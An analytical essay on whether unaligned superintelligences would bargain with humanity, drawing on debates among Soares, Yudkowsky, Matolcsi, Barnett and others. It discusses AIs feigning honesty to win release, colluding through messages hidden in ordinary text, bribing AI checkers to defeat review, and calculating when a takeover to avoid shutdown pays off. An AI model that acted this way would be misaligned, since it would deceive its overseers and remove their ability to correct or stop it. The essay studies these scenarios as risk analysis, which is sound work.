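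Soares's first objection is that a superintelligence would hack or manipulate its way past its captors. Even if it couldn't, he expects that a badly run organization would eventually release it because competitors were close behind.

But suppose one person who can't be manipulated controls the lock. She doesn't fully understand the AI's mind, but thinks there is a 50% chance it will keep the bargain. On average, she would get 25% of the universe. That seems better than she could expect from the next unaligned AI, so she releases this one. Soares thinks this reasoning is fatal, because she would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to her, and that AI would end up with twice as many paperclips.

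Her decision has to depend on whether the AI will keep its side of the deal. Suppose she releases honest AIs with probability h and treacherous ones with probability t. An honest AI can expect 50h units and a treacherous one 100t, so the AI does better by being honest only if h is more than twice t. If she can't tell them apart, h equals t and the AI does better by being treacherous.

Asking for less would help. If she asked for only 1 unit, an honest AI would expect 99h, so she would need to be only about 1% more likely to release honest AIs than treacherous ones. But a treacherous AI might still fool her every time. Soares points out that an honest AI would want to prove its honesty, but a treacherous one would have an even stronger reason to imitate that proof convincingly. Letting either of them argue its case at greater length would also give it more chances to manipulate her.

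A maximizer that betrayed her might not damage its reputation with other superintelligences. Soares imagines it hiding a password in a part of its mind that humans can't interpret. It would cooperate with anyone able to find the password and betray everyone else. Another superintelligence could find the password and see that the maximizer would deal honestly with it, even after betraying humans.

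Humans would also have to specify what they wanted done with their half. Soares uses the simpler example of diamonds, where even the description "four carbon atoms in a tetrahedral pattern" leaves a lot for an alien mind to fill in, and human values are far harder to define. He argues that anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to check both its promise and its understanding of human values would be close to knowing how to build a friendly AI. At that point, they would do better to build one than to bargain with a paperclip maximizer.

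This argument is strongest when the AI promises to do its part after it has become unstoppable. It doesn't rule out deals in which the AI does something useful while humans can still restrain it and humans do their part afterward, though the AI then has to trust the humans.

### Agreements that leave humans out

If superintelligences can check each other's promises and humans can't, several AIs might divide the universe among themselves. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because humans can't reason reliably about superintelligent code.

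The AIs might leave humans out of a deal even if they don't dislike them. If the 20 AIs divided 100 units equally, each would get 5. If they gave humans an equal share, each would get about 4.8, and the AIs would give up about 4.8 units in total. They might accept that if fighting humans would destroy more than 4.8 units. If humans could destroy only 0.01 units, the AIs would have almost no reason to include them on those terms.

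Yudkowsky also thinks that using one AI to check another will fail once the AIs are capable enough. Suppose humans ask a paperclip maximizer to review machine designs by an AI that secretly wants staples. The staple maximizer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approved its designs. If the paperclip maximizer could verify the commitment, it would approve them. The staple maximizer could also hide the code for a new superintelligence in its designs, written so that a superhuman checker could see that the new AI would divide the universe between the two maximizers. In both cases, the humans would know only that the designs had passed review.

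In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues that AIs could ally without reading each other's code, as long as they can communicate with each other faster and more precisely than humans can communicate with them. He imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other by secretly offering help to each. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they meet with each other much more often than with the tribe and understand each other better. They discover the scheme, use the tribe's offers as leverage in their own negotiations, and eventually make each other better offers than the tribe could. Supervised AIs might negotiate in a similar way through messages hidden in the wording of ordinary text.

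A commenter replied that during colonization, rival powers mostly raced and fought each other while local groups took sides. Ruthenis asked how often the colonized had ended up better off for it, especially when they tried to play both sides. The commenter didn't claim that they generally had, but thought that outcomes had varied greatly and that the choice of allies probably mattered, and said that the Cherokee had fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Ruthenis's historical examples are better evidence that the strong can ally against the weak than that they always will.

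The same commenter argued that the AIs might not all be equally hostile, which may be a bigger problem for Ruthenis. Those that shared some human values could form a coalition around those values, much as the Allies did against the Axis powers. AIs with nothing in common might then have to unite against that coalition. Even without any friendly AIs, humans might be useful allies. If two AIs each had 49.5% of the power and humans had 1%, either could gain a majority by joining with humans. But the AIs could also join with each other, and they might trust that alliance more.

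Another commenter doubted that the AIs would get a chance to conspire. Companies could run them as services that answer each request separately and then forget it, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. This would make collusion much harder, but companies also want AI agents that can work on one project for a long time, and those agents need memory. The AIs' owners would also have to keep these limits in place while competitors were dropping them.

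### Could trade be cheaper than a takeover?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who is more optimistic about living with unaligned AIs, argues that a paperclip maximizer could get a job. If the law let it own property and earn a wage, it could spend its income on paperclips without taking the risks of a coup. Exceptionally capable AIs would earn very high wages, while humans could live on their savings, investments and government benefits.

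Barnett thinks AIs would have several reasons to respect human property. Planning a takeover is dangerous, especially if it requires allies who might reveal it. War is wasteful, and theft from humans would weaken laws that AIs also rely on. Newer models would also make each generation of AIs obsolete, so AIs might not want to set a precedent for robbing older, less powerful agents.

Commenters objected that one AI's theft would have little effect on the rule against robbing the old, so each AI might as well steal before the others did. Barnett replied that ordinary laws would deal with individual theft, while the rule would prevent AIs from acting together to take what humans owned. Working people today, for example, could outvote pensioners but don't confiscate their savings. Another commenter pointed to the way people treat farm animals, but Barnett thought this comparison failed because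 animals can't make contracts and don't share a legal system with us.

Hanson's argument depends on AIs continuing to need the legal system that protects humans. Dai had earlier replied that AIs able to merge wouldn't need it. An AI that could pass its goals on to its successor would also have little to fear from becoming obsolete.

An AI's incentive to steal also depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own 50 of 100 units and a paperclip maximizer can lawfully get the other 50. If a takeover would leave it with either everything or nothing, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 50%. If humans own only 1 unit, the chance must be above 99%. So the comfortable retirement Barnett hopes for would give AIs more reason to take over than a poor one would.

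In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein also propose a legal approach, which is to give AIs legal rights. They expect AIs with unwanted goals to compete strategically with humans, as rival nations now compete with each other, and think existing legal institutions are unprepared for this. They focus on human-level AIs. Rights would give such an AI something to lose, but would matter less to a superintelligence that no court could punish.

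### Would a superintelligence rather tax than steal?

An AI too strong to be punished might still choose not to take everything. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) supposes that a paperclip maximizer wants zinc that humans produce. If it steals all the zinc, the humans can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory, so the maximizer may do better to take a smaller share that gives them a reason to stay.

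Suppose the stronger side can either steal 100 units of zinc this year and get only 20 a year afterward, or take 60 every year. If it values each year's zinc at 90% of the previous year's, taking 60 a year is worth 600 units, while stealing everything is worth 100 + 180 = 280. With these payoffs, it will restrain itself as long as it values next year's zinc at more than half of this year's.

Thompson argues that the same calculation can restrain an AI without rivals. A ruler who expects to tax people for a long time has reason to leave them enough to keep producing. If the AI can rob people only once, they could produce just enough to live on unless it pays them in advance. On this account, the worst outcome requires an AI that humans can't punish or escape and that cares too little about the future.

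But Thompson's idea of avoiding the worst still allows terrible outcomes. He considers an AI that enslaves people and looks after them only enough to keep them working. Rivalry also doesn't protect people if the AIs collude, as he acknowledges, so his argument holds only if Yudkowsky and Ruthenis are wrong about what rival AIs would do.

The biggest problem is the assumption that a superintelligence would want what humans produce. Thompson notes that, because of comparative advantage, an AI could be better than humans at mining zinc and still prefer to leave the mining to them while it did something more valuable. But humans also use land and energy. If the AI could replace them with machines that mined 80 units a year from the same land, stealing everything would be worth 100 + 720 = 820 units, compared with 600 for taxing them. A more patient AI would then be more likely to get rid of them,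 because it would gain from the replacement every year.

Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing from humans but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. Humans could offer it a trade to stop, but they would need something to trade. His model is more convincing for the period when AIs still depend on human factories than for the period after they can build their own.

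### When an AI could gain from confronting humans

An AI that humans can switch off might attack even if it doesn't want their property. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward each period. If it cooperates, humans have a fixed chance of shutting it down each period. If it takes over, it suffers a one-time loss, after which humans can never shut it down.

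Suppose an AI earns one unit of reward each period, faces a 1% risk of shutdown each period, and values each period's reward at 99% of the one before. Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25 units. A takeover is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99 units, minus any losses from taking over. The AI does better to take over if those losses are below 48.75 units. For a less patient AI, which values each period's reward at 90% of the one before and faces a 10% risk of shutdown, the threshold is only about 3.7 units.

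Saklakov concludes that if an AI wouldn't lose by attacking, humans who knew this would try to shut it down first, and there could be no stable peace. This resembles a preventive war against a rising power. Saklakov assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, which makes attacking look more attractive. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the patient AI would need about a 51% chance of success even if the attack itself didn't reduce its payoff. If the attack reduced its payoff by 20 units, it would need a 71% chance.

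In another respect, the model may understate the appeal of attacking. The AI earns the same reward each period after taking over as before, so all it gains is safety from shutdown. If humans promised never to shut it down and it believed them, cooperating would be worth 100 units, and it would have no reason to attack. But a paperclip maximizer that took over would also gain factories and raw materials. If those doubled its reward, a takeover would be worth 198 units minus what the AI lost by attacking, and a promise not to shut it down wouldn't be enough to prevent an attack.

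An off switch is also difficult to bargain over. Goldstein points out that an AI becomes weaker if it accepts one and stronger if it gains the right to improve itself. Either concession changes what both sides can demand next. If war broke out, the two sides might also struggle to limit it. Human armies can agree to spare cities or stop at a coastline, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, and perhaps giving AIs territory or a role in democratic institutions. These measures might help with AIs that humans could still fight, the case he set out to analyze.

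### Paying AIs while they are still weak

Humans would get better terms by making deals before the AIs became much more powerful. Suppose an early unaligned AI has a 5% chance of taking over all 100 units of resources and would get nothing if it failed. If it is risk-neutral, it would prefer a deal that gives it more than 5 units to attempting a takeover. If its chance rose to 70%, humans would have to offer more than 70 units.

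One commenter on Barnett's essay suggested using safety measures to create this bargaining power. Humans could monitor AIs closely enough to have a good chance of catching any sabotage, or use several different AIs so that one honest AI could expose the others. The humans would then offer to pay the AIs for their work, but only after confirming that the AIs hadn't betrayed them.

The AI would have to believe that humans would keep their promise. If they offered the early AI 10 units and it thought there was a 40% chance of getting them, the offer would be worth 4 units to it, less than trying a takeover. If it thought the chance was 60%, the offer would be worth 6 units and the AI would accept.

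In a 2025 online debate about such deals, one participant argued that humans might be more trustworthy partners than other AIs. Humans can use courts and contracts, while an AI planning a takeover has already shown it is willing to lie and break the law. Revolutionaries also often turn on each other after they win. An AI that gained little from extra resources might accept a modest payment, and only a few people would need to agree to it.

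The other main participant supported offering deals but didn't expect them to prevent takeovers reliably. Humans seemed unlikely to credibly offer AIs a large share of all future resources, and giving that much away would itself be a serious loss. A few people could give an AI money, but not legal rights that others couldn't take back. Once AIs were capable enough, humans might also be unable to judge which ones had betrayed them. The AIs could try to arrange a takeover that left each of them with some bargaining power afterward, so they wouldn't have to rely on each other's promises.

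By the end, the more optimistic participant agreed that superintelligences would probably become competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might well fail to. Early deals also don't bind later AIs. A payment might persuade one model to reveal a plot or do honest safety research, but its successor could have different goals and a much better chance of taking over. Humans would have to use the time they had gained to make that successor friendly, or at least easier to control.

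### Will there be rivals of similar power?

The arguments for bargaining and strategy-stealing are strongest when several superintelligences have similar power, but there might be only one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists several possible outcomes, including one where competitors soon catch up with the first AGI and one where an unaligned AI takes over.

Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), leans toward a world with many AIs. To leave its rivals behind, the first superintelligence would have to improve itself much faster than they could catch up. If it is three months ahead and each AI doubles its capability every six months, it will be about 1.4 times as capable as its closest rival. With the same lead, it will be eight times as capable if capability doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

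Millidge thinks the slower rates are more realistic. Training a new model has typically taken three to six months, and adding computing power also takes time. Each further improvement also seems to require a larger increase in resources. But he admits that these limits may reflect how companies build AI today. An AI that could keep learning without training a new model might improve much faster.

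A small lead could still grow if a more powerful AI could always gather resources faster. Millidge compares this to strategy games in which a larger empire can build more cities and train more soldiers, which help it grow larger still. But in games with several players, the others usually unite against the leader. An AI 1.4 times as powerful as each of its rivals could beat any one of them but would probably lose to two working together. An AI eight times as powerful could hold off several. The weaker AIs would therefore have to know they were in danger and form a coalition before the lead became too large.

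A superintelligence might use cyberattacks to delete its rivals or quietly damage them during training, before they could resist. Millidge thinks defenders generally have the advantage in cybersecurity but suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking. An AI might also let its rivals survive on Earth but stop them from launching space probes. It would need to keep blocking them for thousands or even millions of years, but it could then claim nearly all of the universe.

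If none of this happens, Millidge expects a small number of AIs to reach a lasting balance of power. He suggests that they might then share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth, much as Slepnev proposed. That would be good for humans only if they could count on at least one of those AIs, because AIs that are evenly matched with each other could all be far more powerful than humanity.

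## Whether friendly AIs can trade if they are rare

Getting an AI to want what humans want may be very difficult, so friendly AIs might be rare. "Rare" could mean that only a few of the many AIs in one world are friendly, that a friendly AI ends up in control in only a few possible futures, or that friendly designs are a tiny fraction of all the minds anyone could build.

Being rare would not in itself stop a friendly AI from trading. What an agent can get through trade depends on the resources it controls and how much others want in return, not on how many agents share its goals. If nine paperclip maximizers held 2 units of resources each and one friendly AI held 82, the friendly AI would be outnumbered but would have most of the power. Even a friendly AI with only 1 of the 100 units could still trade for something others would give up for very little, such as a single planet.

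The fraction of possible minds that are friendly is the least useful for predicting whether friendly AIs can trade, because nobody builds AIs by picking minds at random. Builders usually produce houses even though most ways of arranging bricks are rubble. But if very few possible designs are friendly, developers are more likely to fail to build one, and friendly AIs will be rarer in the other two senses.

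### One friendly AI among ten

In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the future is likely to belong to one superintelligence or several, and which would be safer for humans. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being friendly. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is friendly. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be friendly and can advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population.

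If each of ten AIs independently has a 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But independence is doubtful if companies train their AIs with similar methods and data, because a flaw that made one AI unaligned could easily affect all ten.

| How the ten AIs are related | Chance that at least one is friendly |
|---|---|
| Independent, with a 10% chance each | 65% |
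| Alignment is equally likely to be hard (1% each) or easier (19% each) | 49% |
| Either all are friendly or none are | 10% |

Every row has the same average number of friendly AIs, which is one, so correlation concentrates their resources in fewer futures without reducing the amount they can expect to hold. Anyone who would rather have a small share for certain than a small chance of everything should want companies to use different methods.

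A friendly AI also has to survive long enough to bargain. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI tries to disable the next one before it can defend itself. The attack succeeds if the first AI can prepare it before the second AI has both caught up and built a defense. Suppose the second AI is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to build a defense. An attack that takes 6 days to prepare will succeed, because the defense won't be ready until day 63. If the second AI is only 15 days behind and the attack takes 30 days, the attack will fail, because the defense will be ready on day 18. If the first AI can always attack in time, it disables the other nine, and the chance that a friendly AI survives falls back to 10%.

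Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect an attack to be less likely when there are many AIs, because the attacker would have to defeat every rival and might not know whether it was really the first. But humans could become casualties of a long war between the survivors. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single AI might be safer.

One friendly AI might still be too weak to get much. Suppose ten AIs have 10 units each, and the nine unaligned ones unite against the friendly one, with a 98% chance of winning a war that would destroy 5 units. The friendly AI could expect 0.02 × 95 = 1.9 units from fighting. The coalition could expect the other 93.1, so it would accept a deal only if the friendly AI kept at most 6.9. Even with a deal, the friendly AI would lose at least 3.1 of its 10 units.

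But the nine have different goals, and any of them could be the one left out, as with the three AIs in Taylor's number game. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to small states, which often gain influence by joining coalitions. If the friendly AI mostly wanted Earth left alone, the other nine would give up far less by agreeing than the 5 units a war would destroy.

### Cooperating without contact

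In a future with no friendly AI, no powerful agent would bargain for humans. Some researchers think a friendly AI in another future could bargain for them through acausal trade, an exchange between agents that cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of the other. A friendly AI that controlled one future would make some paperclips, expecting a paperclip maximizer that controlled another to spare the humans there in return.

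Neither AI can affect what the other does, so it isn't obvious why either would go through with the deal. The usual explanation begins with a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983 and Oesterheld retells in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Twenty people each receive a letter and can reply with C or D. A reply of C gives $2 to each of the other 19 people, and a reply of D gives $5 to the person who sent it. The players can't talk to each other, but they learn from the letter that they all think in similar ways.

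A player gets $5 more by choosing D, whatever the others do. But each player gets $5 if everyone chooses D and $38 if everyone chooses C.

Causal decision theory recommends D because it counts only the effects of a choice. Under evidential decision theory, what the choice reveals about the other players also matters. If the players think alike, a player who chooses C learns that the others probably will too. On this view, C is better if choosing it raises each other player's probability of choosing C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality.

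Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe large enough to contain many agents that reason as we do but want different things. Suppose someone who cares only about suffering lives where there is hardly any left. She can reduce it a little more, which is worth 1 to her, or create a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. One of those agents might face the reverse choice in a fascinating world full of suffering. If the two reason in the same way, each one's decision to help the other's values is evidence that the other will help hers.

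This works only if the distant agents care about what happens here, we have some idea of what they want, and we can provide it using few resources. They don't have to be able to help us in return, because helping agents who can't help us gives us evidence that others will help us even though we can't help them. Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth, because they usually have much better evidence about each other than their own choices.

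Rarity can greatly reduce the gains from this kind of cooperation. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats it as a bargaining problem between agents who are uncertain about each other's goals. In a simple version, there are two goals, and each agent thinks a fraction q of the others have the goal it doesn't share. If utility is the square root of resources, the best symmetrical deal is:

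| Fraction thought to have the other goal (q) | Share of resources each agent gives to the other goal | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

When q falls tenfold, the gain falls about a hundredfold, because rare partners contribute less in total and so it is worth giving them less. With logarithmic utility, where the first few resources matter even more, each agent gives the other goal a share equal to q, which is 1% when q is 1%. The effect of rarity depends heavily on how quickly each side's utility levels off.

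Treutlein also proved a folk theorem like the one for programs that read each other's code. If agents treat their own choices as evidence about what the others will choose, any outcome that leaves everyone better off than if they ignored each other can be an equilibrium. As before, the theorem shows that a deal is possible but doesn't determine its terms.

AIs also might not reason this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own behavior along with everything else in their environment. Such an agent cooperates with a copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma because it correctly expects the copy to make the same choice. But a paperclip maximizer and a friendly AI wouldn't be copies of each other, so the link between their decisions could be much weaker.

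In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told language models how similar their partner's reasoning was to their own. In one answer at 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now out of date, cooperated because it expected 1.6 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. In another, it defected because defecting earned more points whatever the partner did. In one answer at 100% similarity, it defected because it reasoned that both players would see that defecting was better. Acausal trade requires each side to predict the other's reasoning, which would be difficult if that reasoning varied this much from one attempt to the next.

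### The price of sparing humans

Suppose a friendly AI wins in a fraction p of possible futures and a paperclip maximizer wins in the rest. Sparing humans would use up a fraction c of the maximizer's resources. If it spares them in all of its futures, it gives up c(1 − p) on average across all futures. If the friendly AI spends a fraction y of its own resources on paperclips, the maximizer gains py on average. The deal is worthwhile for the maximizer only if py is at least c(1 − p), so the friendly AI has to pay at least

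y = c(1 − p)/p.

If friendly AIs win in one future out of a thousand, and sparing humans uses one ten-billionth of the maximizer's resources, then y, the share of its own resources the friendly AI gives up, is about one ten-millionth.

| Fraction of futures where a friendly AI wins | Payment if sparing humans uses up one ten-billionth | Payment if sparing humans uses up one hundred-millionth |
|---|---|---|
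| 50% | 1 ten-billionth | 1 hundred-millionth |
| 10% | 9 ten-billionths | 9 hundred-millionths |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 ten-millionth | 1 hundred-thousandth |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 10% | More than everything |

Friendly AIs can therefore be very rare and still afford the deal. They run out of resources only when p falls to about c.

The second column of payments may be more realistic because the maximizer would lose more than one planet if leaving Earth habitable slowed down its first factories, as Matolcsi (2024) points out in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay makes about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies permanently unreachable. Matolcsi estimates the loss from a year's delay at one hundred-millionth or less, allowing for alien civilizations that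 might claim galaxies first. He thinks enough people would want to save their friends and families that giving up one ten-millionth would be easy. But if the loss were a full one hundred-millionth, that amount would be enough only if friendly AIs won in at least 9% of futures.

The formula assumes that the winner controls equal resources in every future and that the maximizer's utility is linear. It also assumes that the maximizer values paperclips in other futures as much as in its own and is certain of receiving what it is promised. If it saw a 50% chance of receiving it, it would have to be promised twice as much.

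If the unfriendly AI had diminishing returns to resources, the friendly AI would have to give up much less. An AI that controlled a universe would lose little by giving up one planet, but in a future where it had nothing, its first planet would be worth a lot. If its utility in each future were the square root of its resources, with p at 0.001 and c at one ten-billionth, the friendly AI would have to give up only about 2.5 quadrillionths of its resources, or one forty-millionth of the earlier amount. Forethought's proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources could therefore help here too, if the training worked on AIs that turned out unaligned.

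The friendly AI must also have a reason to trade. In the linear case, it gives up at least as many resources on average as the maximizer uses for humans. It gains only if it cares more about a living Earth in a future where the maximizer wins than about somewhat more galaxies in a future where it wins itself. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible wherever it occurs. He supports the deal because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

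Even a successful deal might come too late for most people. Matolcsi expects that an AI would still use weapons of mass destruction if doing so made its takeover more likely to succeed. An extra 1% chance of controlling the universe would be worth far more to it than anything the table lists as an offer for sparing those people.

### Paying simulated AIs

In Matolcsi's version of the deal, a friendly AI that has won would simulate many worlds like ours in which an unaligned AI is about to take over. The simulations would be detailed enough to fool an AI that was only just capable of taking over. If the simulated AI bound itself never to harm humans and left them free on Earth, it would get 10 real planets. Otherwise, it would get at most a computer to run on. It would have to make this commitment before becoming intelligent enough to work out whether its world was real.

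An unaligned AI in the real world wouldn't know that its world was real. Sparing humans would lose it one planet if the world was real and gain it ten if the world was simulated. So a paperclip maximizer should spare them if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that it is in one of these simulations.

Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson on the SL4 mailing list. Soares had argued that humans couldn't trick a superintelligence with simulations, but Matolcsi thought this argument refuted only weaker versions of the idea, such as those that run the simulations with today's technology or demand half the universe.

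In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq replied that an unaligned AI that won could also run simulations of young AIs, and reward the ones that ignored humans. If unaligned AIs won far more often than friendly ones, they could run far more simulations. Matolcsi answered that simulations would take few resources to run, and that the outcome would depend on the rewards offered. Some humans would give up many planets to save Earth, while an AI with linear utility would have no reason to match that offer.

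Bushnaq also doubted that the number of simulations mattered at all. A paperclip maximizer that cares about the total number of paperclips will consider how likely humans were to win and how much they would give it if they did. A million simulations that each get it 10 planets are worth no more to it than one accurate prediction that gets it 10 million. Soares similarly objected that an AI which cares about the outside world doesn't care how many copies of itself are in simulations.

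Matolcsi agreed that this was true for an ideal expected utility maximizer. But he thought the first AI to take over might reason less carefully and be influenced by a high chance of being in a simulation. Simulations might also be the only way for a friendly AI to predict what an unaligned one would do. So simulations might make the offer more convincing to some AIs, but they can't make up for a friendly AI having too few resources to trade.

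### How many futures have a friendly winner?

The payment formula depends on the fraction of futures in which a friendly AI wins, which could be very different from our confidence that one will. Suppose we think humanity has a 20% chance of building a friendly AI. This could mean that a friendly AI wins in about 20% of the futures that start from here. It could also mean that we see a 20% chance that alignment is easy enough for a friendly AI to win in nearly all of them, and an 80% chance that it is so hard that one wins in almost none. If alignment is that hard, friendly AIs might be too rare to rescue anyone.

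Soares thought the outcome was probably settled in this second way. Most people in the discussion treated possible futures as branches of a quantum multiverse, in which every possible result of a quantum event really happens somewhere. Soares suggested that a doomed civilization might be 75 lucky coin flips away from success. That would make p about 1 in 38 billion trillion, so low that the survivors would struggle to buy the losers even one star if they spent everything they had.

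Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought this couldn't be right for futures that start from today. Greenblatt pointed out that quantum chance partly determines which people are born. If Soares's work reduced the risk of an AI takeover by even one ten-billionth, then a single chance event around his conception had already made a difference of that size, which is more than a trillion times the fraction he had suggested. Matolcsi argued that if nothing that happened now could change the outcome by more than Soares's figure, Soares would do more good by buying malaria nets.

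Soares replied that he had meant the figure mainly for the extreme case of people who already see the AI's factories approaching and hope that other versions of themselves survived. He agreed that 75 lucky events starting fifty years ago would very likely be enough. His best guess was still that a doomed civilization starting today would need more than 75, but he hadn't thought about it in detail.

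We could therefore look for help from futures that split off from ours earlier, since more of those would have friendly winners. But their inhabitants would be less like us and would have many more lost worlds to rescue. Greenblatt suggested looking to alien civilizations too. He guessed that evolved life might end up controlling about half of all resources, and thought that if it controlled even a thousandth, avoiding the worst killing would probably take relatively few resources. Civilizations could insure one another, with those that succeed helping those that fail. Soares expected that the successful ones would have to contribute a lot, because if alignment is very hard, most members would fail together.

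How much credit humans would deserve also depends on who the rescuers are. Matolcsi argued that our decision to pay if we win is evidence that similar civilizations will pay if they win, so our own decision is part of what saves us. Soares compared this to a child who sees a firefighter rescue a woman from a burning building and thinks, "I would do that too, if I were big and strong." The comparison fits well if the rescuers are distant aliens whose decisions have little to do with ours. Matolcsi thought it failed if they were genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions would be much more closely linked to ours.

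### Would the winners pay?

Once a friendly AI has won and knows that its people are safe, it has nothing left to gain in its own future. The deal still requires it to give resources to a paperclip maximizer that it can never observe and that may not exist. Matolcsi worried that he himself might lose interest in the deal once he and his friends were safe, so he wanted to commit in advance to honoring it.

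Dai replied that nothing we do today could bind our future selves. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever got rich, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought that an adult might well keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. Dai doubted that our future selves would do the same, because a rich person today hardly notices such a small loss, while a future utilitarian would see it as an enormous number of happy lives that never happened.

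An unaligned AI might make the deal even though it wouldn't know whether the winners would honor it. If it thought there was a 1% chance that they would, the friendly AI would have to offer 100 times as much. At a p of 0.001, that would raise the offer from one ten-millionth to one hundred-thousandth, which the friendly AI could still spare.

Under some decision theories, the winner has a reason to give up some resources even if it never promised to. In updateless decision theory, which Dai invented, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned which future it was in. Someone who didn't yet know whether her civilization would succeed might gladly agree to give up a little if it succeeded, in return for rescue if it failed. But Dai no longer fully endorses the theory, and DiGiovanni rejects it because he cares only about the real world and sees no reason to act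 as if he also cared about worlds that turned out not to exist.

This objection is weaker if the other futures exist, as branches of a quantum multiverse or as distant parts of a very large universe. Then the people a friendly AI could rescue are as real as the people in its own future. The friendly AI would still need to believe that its choice was linked to the maximizer's.

### Why would an AI choose to save humans?

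A friendly AI would also have to decide which of the many possible unaligned goals to devote resources to. In Soares's example, only a few of the lost futures belong to paperclip maximizers, and others belong to AIs that want giant gold obelisks or something else. Survivors might not know which AI had killed the people they hoped to save.

Matolcsi answered that friendly AIs could choose which goal to serve at random, in proportion to how often AIs with each goal win. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common unaligned goals. In each future where a friendly AI wins, it picks one of them and devotes to it all the resources it sets aside for trade. Each goal then gets a thousandth of those resources, and in return AIs with that goal spare humans in a thousandth of the futures where friendly AIs lose. The exchange rate is the same as if every unaligned AI wanted paperclips. So it wouldn't matter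 much if friendly designs were a tiny fraction of all possible minds, as long as friendly AIs could work out which goals were common.

Soares doubted that they could do this accurately enough, but he changed his mind after Matolcsi offered him a bet and the two discussed its terms. He conceded that a friendly AI could wait until some species in its own region of space was about to release an unaligned AI, and use that AI as its random sample. Another commenter wasn't convinced, because they thought an ideal reasoner could distinguish most imagined histories from real ones and so could often tell that it wasn't in a simulation.

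Soares thought the concession made the idea look more like a sale to aliens. A friendly civilization that met a paperclip maximizer could openly give it one star in exchange for its creators, and give the creators a second star to live on, with no simulation involved. This might happen, but Soares expected the buyers to act mostly from kindness or for purposes of their own, rather than because humans would have done the same for them. He expected any future humans got this way to be strange rather than nice.

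Other agents could also bid for the same planet. Soares imagined an AI in another doomed future offering to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer turned its last planet into staples. If that AI valued every planet equally, it would have no reason to give up more than one planet to gain another when both futures were equally likely, so friendly AIs that badly wanted to save a living Earth could outbid it. The more serious competition would come from agents that also cared much more about one planet than the next, including some that wanted humans for purposes humans would hate.

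### Could the offer invite threats?

A reputation for paying to save people could invite extortion. If a friendly AI always paid 10 planets for each inhabited planet that another AI spared, a paperclip maximizer might populate 100 planets to demand 1,000 planets for not killing everyone on them. The friendly AI could avoid this by paying only for people who existed before the takeover, or by ignoring any harm that an AI planned only because it hoped to be paid.

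Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, called acausal trade "potentially really scary" and advised against committing to the scheme now. He thought people should promise only to consider it carefully after superintelligence arrives. Matolcsi agreed that a blanket commitment would be a mistake if nobody had worked out how to handle blackmail.

Treutlein shows why this is hard to settle in theory. Agents that never communicate can't refuse a deal, so it isn't clear which outcome counts as their disagreement point. It could be what happens if they all ignore each other, or what happens if each does whatever would most improve its bargaining position. In the second case, the Nash bargaining solution can leave an agent worse off than if everyone had ignored each other.

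The friendly AI's own offer could also be a threat. Matolcsi tries to avoid this by proposing that it reward AIs that cooperate and never torture those that don't. His main offer gives a paperclip maximizer a chance of extra planets and takes nothing away. But he also considers an AI that cares only about its own survival. It would be certain to survive in the simulation if it handed power to a friendly successor, would have a 50% chance if it only spared humans, and at most 25% if it did neither.

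Suppose such an AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in a simulation. If it ignores the offer, its chance of survival is at most 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 25% = 32.5%, assuming it would certainly survive in the real world. If nobody had planned any simulations, its chance would have been 100%. Matolcsi argues that the simulated AIs are still better off than if they had never existed. But for an AI that wants the best odds of survival, the simulations only make refusing worse, and Soares expects a sane AI to ignore that kind of pressure. If the friendly AI could predict this, it would have no reason to run the simulations.
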